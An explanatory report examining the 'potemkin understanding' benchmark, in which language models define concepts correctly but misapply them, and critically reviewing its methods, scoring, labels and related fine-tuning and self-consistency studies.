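# Illusory conceptual understanding in language models and whether fine-tuning removes it

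## Concepts, benchmarks and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Researchers have tried to measure this gap and to close it by training the model further.

In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", and the words before the gap were "Lies a lonely cat, sitting". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", GPT-4o said no.

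A person who knew the definition, and could hear that the two words do not rhyme, would be unlikely to write "soft". The word sounds closer to "frost" and "lost", which end the other pair of lines. The correct definition gave an illusion of understanding. Fine-tuning on a few hundred ABAB poems with correct rhymes might well remove this mistake, but it is much less obvious that it would help with sonnets, or with anything outside poetry.

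### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

In this report, a concept is a rule or category that classifies many cases. "Haiku" is a concept because it divides all possible poems into haiku and everything else, whereas Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a single fact. Nobody can check every case a concept covers, so any test of understanding needs a sample of cases and an argument that the sample is enough.

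For language models, the sample is usually a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. One way to check it is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, in a pattern that separates them from tests of other abilities. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 38.2% drew on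 human exams or other existing sources.

Human exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues build their potemkin framework on the observation that a model's errors need not follow the human pattern. A model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But using that score to judge what the model can do outside the exam, as we would with a person, requires separate evidence.

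The LessWrong post *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper* objects that students also memorise definitions and typical problems, and pass exams without deep understanding. So exams are imperfect tests of understanding for people too, and the difference between people and language models may be one of degree.

Models can also pass tests by using a surface cue, a feature of wording, format or order that predicts the right answer without the concept being applied. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, a model might be told that a tree crashed through a roof and that "it" now needs to be repaired, then have to choose what "it" refers to. Text about repaired roofs is far more common than text about repaired trees, so word statistics alone favour the right answer. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes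 how Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for this by turning the sentences into nonsense that no human could be expected to answer. The model RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a case with an even cruder cue. Researchers trained the small model GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it did so reliably, partly by relying on which actor the review named. Swapping in an actor whose name was associated with the opposite verdict often flipped the answer.

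### Training a finished model further

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the trainer supplies example questions with target answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers use fine-tuning on specially formatted examples to make a text predictor follow instructions. Nothing in the procedure separates learning a concept from learning whatever else the target answers have in common. If every "yes" example happens to be longer than every "no" example, the model can learn to answer by length instead of learning the concept.

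Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. Where the model multiplies by a matrix W of, say, 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, not the 16.8 million in W. The correction is also easy to remove. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) fits a LoRA correction to a handful of answered examples, tests the model on a related question, and resets the correction before the next group.

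In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from human raters, as when developers fit chatbots to people's preferences, or from a program that checks the final answer. Nobody has to write target answers, but the training favours whatever raises the score, which can differ from what the score's designer intended.

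### How far an improvement reaches

Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model on two hundred short stories, each labeled for whether the main character commits the sunk cost fallacy, irrationally continuing something because of what one has already put into it. In one story, a woman sits through a dreadful film because she paid for the ticket. After fine-tuning, the model labels all two hundred stories correctly. Test questions can fall into five levels, according to how much they differ from that training.

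| Level of transfer | Test question | What success still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | The film story again, in other words | The model may remember the story |
| New items | A firm keeps funding a failing project because it has already spent millions | The model may react to phrases like "already spent" |
| New task | Write a story that shows the fallacy, or change one line so that a story no longer does | The gain may stop at this one concept |
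| New concepts | Does a seller overvalue a mug merely because she owns it (the endowment effect)? | The gain may stop at psychological biases |
| New domain | Is this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone? | The model may just be better at answering questions of this form |

The order is only rough, because training can transfer less well to a new task than to new content. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) compares ways of training a model to match human ratings of how words relate to the senses and to movement. Training on ratings in one language helped in another, though less than training in the same language. Training in a question-and-answer format barely helped the model match the ratings.

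Sometimes the gains from fine-tuning do not extend even to new items. Ananya reports an experiment by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two, with worked steps for the smaller ones. The model was nearly perfect on problems from its training but did poorly on problems it had not seen. Some of its correct answers included wrong intermediate steps.

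Fine-tuning can also raise a test score without improving the ability being tested. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines fine-tuning that teaches models to predict their own behaviour. Their predictions became more accurate on one test, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the training had made each model more typical. For one training method, on a Llama model, this effect accounted for the whole gain. With another method, a gain remained on all four base models after accounting for the effect, but it did not carry over consistently to two other tests.

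Another check is whether the model has kept its other abilities. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), one aim was to make a model's answers shorter, and a second model rated each answer for accuracy and relevance in case the short ones had become empty. Fine-tuning closed 86.9% of the gap to the target length by the median, but by the mean it moved 16.5% the wrong way, largely because the fine-tuned model had started to repeat itself. Fine-tuning can also damage the trained skill itself. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) covers five small models fine-tuned on 200 examples about whether it is already too late to act. Four improved by 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points, but the fifth, which had started out best, fell by 25.

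### Correcting a score for guessing

A model that guesses gets about half of yes-or-no questions right and about a quarter of four-option questions. Chance correction rescales scores so that guessing gives the same score on average, however many options a question has.

The first form measures failure. It divides the model's error by the error of guessing:

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. A model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right scores 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. With two options, the formula doubles the error rate.

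The second form measures success, often as agreement between two judges:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, two reviewers who agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions score (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. For the same data, this score and its equivalent on the reverse scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, add up to 1. Bean and colleagues report a mean of 0.524 for their own reviewers on a measure where 1 is perfect, which would correspond to raw agreement of about 76% on a two-option question.

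*Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper* criticizes doubling the error, which "seems like a way to inflate the numbers". The rescaling is legitimate, since without it a yes-or-no test would look easier than a writing task where guessing gets nothing right. But the corrected figure is easy to misread, because 0.40 looks like 40% wrong when the model got 20% wrong. The value for chance also needs care, because answering "yes" every time scores 50% if half the correct answers are "yes" and 80% if four-fifths of them are. Two models in the test about acting too late answered "yes" to every scenario.

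### Innocent explanations

If a model defines a concept correctly but then gives a wrong answer, a test has to rule out several more ordinary causes before the error shows a failure to apply the concept.

- The task may be hard for people too. Without human scores on the same questions there is no telling, and only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.
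- The format may be unfamiliar. A model can know the answer and still fail to put it into the required layout, such as the structured data format JSON.
- The prompt may be ambiguous, or leave out something that people fill in without noticing. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could miss that the person would see the popcorn. Many errors of this kind disappeared once researchers spelled out what such details imply.
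- The label may be wrong. Whether the writer of an online post shows the sunk cost fallacy is a matter of judgement. Mancoridis and colleagues had three psychologists label each post for such biases and kept the majority verdict, which can mean two against one.
- The result may be random variation. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and small tests add noise of their own. The scores in the test about acting too late all fall on multiples of 12.5 points, as they would with only eight scored items. On a test that small, the fifth model's loss of 25 points would be two answers. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

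### Behaviour and what lies behind it

There is also a dispute about what "understanding" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the dispute with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. If understanding means reliable performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If it depends on what is inside the system, EQUATION understands them better, because it represents how distance depends on time. Part of this disagreement can be tested without inspecting either program, by asking about a time that is not in the table. The more distant levels of transfer test a fine-tuned model in the same way.

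Behaviour alone does not show why a model fails. Queloz and Beckmann dispute the word "illusion" for the ABAB case, since GPT-4o explained the scheme and recognised the failed rhyme. They argue that a model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality. The one that could find a rhyme for "out" might be missing, inactive, or active but outweighed by others, and the model would produce the same wrong word in each case. They cite work on balancing parentheses in which researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms inside a model and accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, so the model already had the means to do the task. The experiments on defining and applying concepts mostly measure behaviour. A few add evidence from inside the model, for instance through activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

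Queloz and Beckmann expect a model that lacks a mechanism to need deeper pre-training, while further training of the finished model may be enough if the mechanism is present but inactive or overridden by others. Successful fine-tuning does not establish which was the case. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* points out that recovery after training shows that the ordinary test understated what the model could achieve, but not whether the model already had all the knowledge.

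## The potemkin benchmark

The ABAB example is a single mistake in one poem, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They call the mistakes potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. Their paper sets out formally when an exam for people can also test a model. It also reports an experiment that compares how well seven models define 32 concepts with how well they use them.

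### Interpretations and keystone sets

The account starts from X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For the haiku, X contains both poems and candidate definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0,1} that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). Mancoridis and colleagues call the one correct interpretation f*. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, both f* and the misunderstandings. For someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5, f assigns 0 to every real haiku and 1 to every 5-8-5 poem.

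A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings in X such that if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. So a person who gets everything in S right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem of three short lines. The table gives their verdicts on four poems, along with those of an imaginary language model.

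| Interpretation | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (5-8-5) | Poem C (3-4-3) | Poem D (5-7-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Five, eight, five" | no | yes | no | no |
| "Any three short lines" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model | yes | no | no | no |

Poem B is a keystone set by itself, because people with either misunderstanding get it wrong. Poems A and C together form another. A exposes the 5-8-5 belief and C exposes the belief about short lines, so both are needed. The model answers both sets correctly. It then rejects poem D, a valid haiku that nobody in this small population would reject.

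A model has potemkin understanding of a concept when its interpretation f matches the correct interpretation f* on every string in a keystone set but differs from f* on other strings. Each string where the two differ is a potemkin. Poem D is a potemkin because f and f* differ on it.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The main formal result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. If a model's interpretation belongs to F_h and the model passes the keystone set, its interpretation must be f*, because the keystone set rules out every other interpretation in F_h. This argument requires only that every interpretation a model can have is also a possible human one, so the tests remain valid if models lack some human misunderstandings.

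A potemkin therefore shows that the exam the model passed is not a valid test for models. A different exam, designed around the errors models make, might still be valid. Mancoridis and colleagues write that their results "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". Their main experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because its exam consists of defining a concept, and few existing benchmarks consist of definition questions. For ordinary benchmark questions, they rely on a second procedure, in which models grade their own answers.

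Nobody has a list of F_h, so calling something a keystone set is always a judgement about people. The benchmark rests on the judgement that people who can clearly define a concept have understood it. In the preprint, an accurate definition of a haiku is enough for us to be confident that a person understands the concept. The published version by Mancoridis and colleagues adds that the person should "provide a few examples", but the experiment requires only the definition.

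The framework also assumes each model has a single f. A model that accepts a poem in one conversation and rejects it in the next violates this assumption, and the researchers measure that kind of incoherence separately.

### Thirty-two concepts and who labelled them

Twelve of the concepts are literary techniques, including haiku and accismus, which is pretending to refuse something one wants. Nine are from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse. The remaining eleven are psychological biases, such as the spotlight effect, which is overestimating how much other people notice you.

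The seven models are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen2-VL (72B), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Each model first defined every concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues graded the 224 definitions themselves. A definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to include the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and the use of iambic pentameter throughout.

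Each model also answered three kinds of application question. In classification, the model determines whether a case is an instance of the concept. In constrained generation, it writes a new instance that meets extra conditions. In editing, it turns a non-instance into an instance, or the reverse. The number of answers and the source of the labels differ a lot between domains.

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
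|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 840 answers; the researchers wrote or collected the cases | 630 answers; economics PhD students wrote the cases | 560 answers; majority of three psychologists |
| Constrained generation | 84 answers; graded by the researchers | 63 answers; graded by a program | 77 answers; graded by psychologists |
| Editing | 84 answers; graded by the researchers | 630 answers; graded by a program | 77 answers; graded by psychologists |

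With the definitions, these come to 3,269 answers, although the stated total is 3,159.

For literary techniques and game theory, the classification task used ten cases per concept, five true examples and five false ones. Some of the literary cases came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen them. For psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are overreacting, and asked about two biases per post.

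The conditions for generation also varied. A literary prompt combined a theme, a rule about form and a required word, each drawn at random from a list of twenty that GPT-4o had written. For example, the model might have to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In game theory the conditions were mostly numerical, such as a 3 × 3 payoff matrix with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. For biases, the model had to illustrate two and avoid a third.

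Mancoridis and colleagues say that the psychologists' labels for generation were decided by majority vote. But according to their appendix, six psychologists each judged two concepts for all seven models, which gives 84 judgements for 77 answers, too few for a majority vote on each. If the appendix is complete, most of these labels are one psychologist's opinion.

### What the models got wrong

The models defined concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The potemkin rate is the share of application questions a model gets wrong about concepts it defined correctly. Because only 13 definitions failed, this filter removes very little, and the rates are close to plain error rates. Classification is the exception, because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error there to account for guessing, which scores 50%.

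| Model | Classification rate | Classification accuracy | Generation rate | Editing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 71.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 75.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 73.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 73% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 71.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 76.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 67% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
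| Overall | 0.55 | 72.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The accuracy column shows results without the doubling. For classification, half of 0.55 is 0.275, so the models got 27.5% of questions wrong and 72.5% right. The generation and editing scores aren't doubled, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong.

The published version of the paper gives a different overall figure for classification, 0.44. This must be a slip, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest rate for any single model, which is 0.47. The seven models' rates average 0.55, the figure also given in that version's appendix.

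Differences between models are mostly too small to interpret. Each model wrote only 32 generation answers, so the standard errors for that task are 0.08 or 0.09, and the five models with potemkin rates between 0.38 and 0.43 are indistinguishable. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not help consistently. The model had the lowest rate in classification but tied for the highest in editing.

The differences between domains are much larger, and they change direction with the task. Averaged over the seven models, the classification rate is 0.42 in game theory and 0.69 for psychological biases, while the generation rate is 0.71 in game theory and 0.16 for biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of biases, yet its classification rate for them was 0.62. If the tasks merely revealed how well each model grasped each concept, one would expect models to do badly in the same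 domain on every task. How a task tests a concept seems to matter at least as much as which concept it tests.

### Errors that may not be about the concept

In the generation task, a model can fail a question while getting the concept right. The researchers report labelling answers by whether they met the prompt's constraints. Some literary prompts forbid adjectives, and others forbid pronouns, so a good analogy containing the word "it" could count as a failure to apply "analogy". Several of the game theory prompts require working backwards from the answer, which is a fair test of skill with equilibria but also tests arithmetic. For example, to build a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with probability 0.3, a model has to find payoffs that make the opponent indifferent at exactly that probability.

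Some generation prompts asked for a symmetric game in which every number in the payoff matrix was unique, regardless of which player it belonged to. Read literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same strategy in a symmetric game get the same payoff, so some number must appear twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation question in game theory. But Gemini classified game theory cases with 82% accuracy, so it probably understood the concepts better than its generation score suggests.

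The automatic grading may have made mistakes as well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online copy of the benchmark's data, includes an editing question about a couple on a first date who each choose to dress up or dress down. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. The model has to change the example into a symmetric game. GPT-4o changed both of those payoffs to 3 and was marked correct, while Gemini changed both to 2 and was marked incorrect. Neither model changed the other payoffs, so the two games are equally symmetric. Perhaps the grading program could not parse Gemini's layout, or something later in the answer made it wrong.

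One such case is weak evidence of how often this happened, but its domain matters because game theory supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, and a program graded all of them. The overall editing rate of 0.40 therefore mostly reflects game theory. It would be about 0.35 if each domain had equal weight.

### How people would do

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so there is no human potemkin rate for comparison. They consider the objection that people would fail too, and respond with examples of mistakes that someone who understands the concept would not make.

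Some of these examples are convincing. One model was asked for a line that would make a Reddit post show the sunk cost fallacy. It suggested "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is close to the opposite of the fallacy. Another was asked to change a game so that it was no longer symmetric, and produced a symmetric one.

Other examples are weaker. One question asks for words to follow "Further" to form an anapest (two unstressed syllables and then a stressed one). The model answered "than before", which is wrong, but "further" is normally stressed on its first syllable, so it is hard to see what the right answer would have been. For the spotlight effect, the researchers list as a mistake a line in which the writer feels that everyone is watching her but knows that they probably aren't, though many people would accept that as an example of the effect.

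A proper human baseline would not be hard to collect. Researchers could ask people to define the concepts, then score those who succeed on the same application questions. Even the rate of agreement among the three psychologists who judged each pairing of post and bias would have helped, but the paper doesn't report it. People who understand haiku would surely do better than GPT-4o at completing them, but it is much less obvious that people would do better on the mixed-strategy questions, especially without pen and paper.

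The missing baseline hardly affects the finding that models often misapply concepts they can define, but it does affect the claim that makes these errors potemkins, which is that no person would make them after giving a correct definition. If some students memorise the definition of a haiku and still misjudge poems, then F_h contains an interpretation that gets the definition right and some poems wrong. In that case the definition is not a keystone set, and a model that fails in the same way may be failing like a person.

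### Requiring some correct applications first

Mancoridis and colleagues concede part of this point. They note that we may not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter exam, in which a model has to define the concept and also answer k classification questions correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Among models that did better than guessing, the average rate of understanding across concepts rose from 0.19 when the exam had no classification questions to 0.40 when it had four.

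They call this a modest gain, and a model that has defined a concept and applied it correctly four times still fails more often than not. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that has a 0.91 probability of getting each question right, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 39% of the time.

The figure would have stayed flat if a model were equally likely to get any question right, whatever the concept, because four correct answers would not help predict the next ten. It doubled, so models seem to apply some concepts fairly reliably and others badly. A few application questions help to tell these apart, but the definition alone does not. The exact numbers need some caution, because literary techniques and game theory have only ten labelled cases per concept, and the strictest version of this exam would need fourteen.

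### Reddit posts and doubled errors

Critics have also questioned the labels for psychological biases. A Reddit post may leave out the facts needed to judge whether its writer shows naive cynicism (assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself). In one editing question, a woman's husband will not try the tres leches cake she made. The model must add a line that makes it obvious that she does not show the IKEA effect, which is overvaluing something because you made it yourself. Models were supposed to remove a bias only where the psychologists had found one, so the psychologists must have thought that she overvalued her cake. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that she was actually complaining that her husband did not value her effort, which is different from overvaluing the cake herself. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, none of the recorded answers to this question was correct.

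The objection has some force but explains only a small part of the result. Without the Reddit posts, the overall potemkin rate for classification falls from 0.55 to about 0.49, which means accuracy rises from 72.5% to about 75%. The game theory cases have right answers that anyone can check, and the models still got about one in five of them wrong.

The critic who thought that doubling the error inflated the numbers published a corrected table that halves all three columns, giving overall error rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only the first, for classification, is right, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification errors. The individual results confirm this. GPT-4o's generation rate in game theory is 0.78, or seven wrong answers out of nine, and halving it would give an impossible three and a half. The table therefore shows half the actual raw error rates for generation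 and editing. It also hides that classification has the lowest raw error of the three tasks and looks hardest only after the correction for guessing.

### Whether a correct definition is a safe starting point

All of this assumes that a model that writes a correct definition knows the definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers asked newer models to judge definitions instead of writing them. They took the definitions from an international standard for software engineering vocabulary and made an altered version of each, which gave them 4,618 pairs after they dropped definitions too short to alter.

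They altered 2,678 of the definitions by deleting a phrase. For example, "standby redundancy" means keeping spare elements inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element, and the altered version stops at "until a failure occurs". In the other 1,940, they replaced key words with related but wrong ones. They picked many of the replacements by comparing word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) and choosing words fairly similar to the original but not synonyms.

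Ejaz and colleagues expected models to recognise nearly all the correct definitions and struggle with the altered ones, but they found the reverse for five of the six model configurations. The last column below averages the two scores, so a model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, would get 50%.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
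| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

The high scores for catching altered definitions are therefore not very impressive. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 96.2% of them, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient and missed over half of the definitions with a deleted phrase.

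To see why the models went wrong, Ejaz and colleagues read 200 of each model's explanations. Most of the models usually rejected correct definitions by inventing a fault. In 62% of its wrongful rejections, however, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a coherent criticism but held the definition to too strict a standard. Claude Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient. In 62% of the cases where it accepted an altered definition, it discussed the flaw and then excused it.

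Some mistakes occurred because the model already knew the concept. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened definition of standby redundancy, but its explanation mentioned the failure of the primary element, the phrase the researchers had deleted. It had supplied the missing phrase from its own knowledge without detecting the omission. Someone who knows the subject well could easily do the same. Ejaz and colleagues say that such omissions would be hard for people to spot, but they did not test any people.

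The prompt has a more basic problem. As printed in the paper, it consists of the question "Is this technical definition correct?" followed by the definition, with no place for the term. If the models never saw the term, they had to guess what each text was supposed to define, and rejecting it would often have been reasonable. That could account for much of the apparent bias towards rejection. It is also debatable whether a definition with a phrase missing is false or just less precise.

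Even with those reservations, the study is relevant to the potemkin benchmark. Writing a definition and judging one are different tasks, and a model could write a correct definition by reproducing a sentence from its training data. In the framework of Mancoridis and colleagues, candidate definitions belong to X just as poems do. If a model writes a correct definition of a concept and then rejects another correct definition, it has produced a potemkin before anyone shows it an example. Nobody has measured how often this happens, because models did not write definitions in the study of software terms and did not judge any in the potemkin benchmark.

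Well-known concepts like the haiku are probably safer here than terms from an engineering standard, but a better filter would ask the model both to write the definition and to pick it out from near misses. This would also be useful in fine-tuning experiments. If a model starts with patchy knowledge of a definition, training might improve its answers about examples by repairing that knowledge, and the gap between defining and applying would have been smaller than it looked.

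### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Apart from work that fine-tunes models on the benchmark, nobody appears to have published a rerun of its three application tasks on newer models. The copy at Stanford AIMS Lab covers eleven models, but none is newer than GPT-4.5 preview and o3-mini, both from early 2025. It ranks o3-mini first, with 99% of its recorded answers correct, and GPT-4o last, with 71%. O3-mini's score does not mean that it had closed the gap, because in the experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues it judged examples it had written itself and never took the three application tasks. The ranking also puts Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the scores are barely comparable.

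More recent evidence concerns a related ability, working out what other people know and believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, compares models' accuracy on questions about a character's mental state with their accuracy on questions that require using the answer, such as predicting what the character will do. On a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Every model had a gap of at least 21 percentage points on that test.

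On another test, OpenToM, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On a third, DynToM, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on questions about how mental states change than on questions about what they are. A gap between stating and using knowledge was therefore still easy to find in some models in late 2026, but its size depended heavily on the test. Potemkin rates probably depend on the test too, since they ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 between domains on a single task, a variation that the overall averages don't show.

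## Models judging their own examples and answers

A model that misapplies a concept could have a wrong but stable idea of it, like a person who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. It could also have no stable idea of it, a possibility that the potemkin framework leaves out. One way to tell the difference is to have the model judge its own examples and answers. This test needs no answer key, so it is easy to run on almost any concept, but a model can also score well by marking its own mistakes as correct.

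Before the potemkin benchmark, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* that GPT-4's answers were consistent with its own judgments of them only 76% of the time. They also proposed a way to improve this consistency. Their opening example is ChatGPT, which in September 2023 gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

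### The incoherence test

Mancoridis and colleagues tested the seven models from their benchmark plus o1-mini and o3-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, or 320 passages per model. In a separate query, the same model then judged whether each passage was an instance of the concept.

Incoherence is the share of passages where this verdict contradicts the original instruction, doubled so that guessing scores 1. Because half the passages are non-examples, a model that always answers "yes" also scores 1.

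The average incoherence score was 0.22. O3-mini had the lowest score, 0.03, which means it contradicted itself on about 5 of its 320 passages. GPT-4o had the highest, 0.64, or about 102 passages. Models were most coherent about psychological biases (0.12) and least coherent about game theory (0.31).

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from mistaken ideas. That may be true of some models, but more incoherent models aren't consistently worse at applying concepts to other material. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent, yet of the seven models in the main benchmark, only DeepSeek-R1 classified examples better. Qwen2-VL had the worst or joint worst potemkin rate on all three application tasks, but its incoherence score was only 0.13. Its errors look more like stable misconceptions or trouble with the tasks themselves.

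Low incoherence doesn't show that the examples are right either. The copy of the data at Stanford AIMS Lab includes a passage in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to illustrate the pseudocertainty effect, where people treat an outcome as certain although it depends on an earlier stage of chance. Claude offers a choice between a 25% chance of $1,000 and a two-stage game with a 75% chance of reaching the second stage, where players are sure to win $1,000. Claude writes that both options give a 25% chance of winning, but the game gives 75%, so it is reasonable to prefer it for its better odds. Claude then accepted the passage as a valid example, which counts as a correct answer. A model trained to agree with itself could make mistakes like this every time and still have an incoherence score of 0.

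### GPT-4o's non-example of iterated dominance

Another passage from the same site shows the opposite problem, in which a model writes something correct and then misjudges it. Iterated dominance simplifies a game by repeatedly deleting any strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. GPT-4o had to write a non-example and produced this game, where the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

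| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Up | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| A plays Down | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

A does better with Up if B plays Left (3 against 1) and with Down if B plays Right (4 against 2). B does better with Right if A plays Up (3 against 2) and with Left if A plays Down (4 against 1). Neither player has a strategy that is always worse, so no strategy can be deleted. GPT-4o's non-example and its explanation are both correct.

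The second prompt was "Is the following an instance of the concept Iterated Dominance?", followed by the passage. The correct answer is no, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists GPT-4o's answer as incorrect. The site shows the passage but not GPT-4o's answer, which was presumably yes.

That may not show any confusion about dominance, because "the following" could refer to the game or to the whole passage. The passage defines iterated dominance, checks both players for dominated strategies, and concludes that the method cannot start. Such a text is, in a loose sense, an instance of iterated dominance. But the passage explicitly calls the game a non-example, so a careful reader could answer "no" without knowing any game theory.

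O3-mini wrote a very similar passage about strict dominance, with a definition, a game and a statement that it was a non-example. It judged that passage correctly, so the wording doesn't force the mistake. The site shows ten sample passages from this test. All of them state or plainly imply whether they are meant as examples, and the models judged nine correctly. So a model can get a low incoherence score just by reading the label, and misreading the question can give it a high one.

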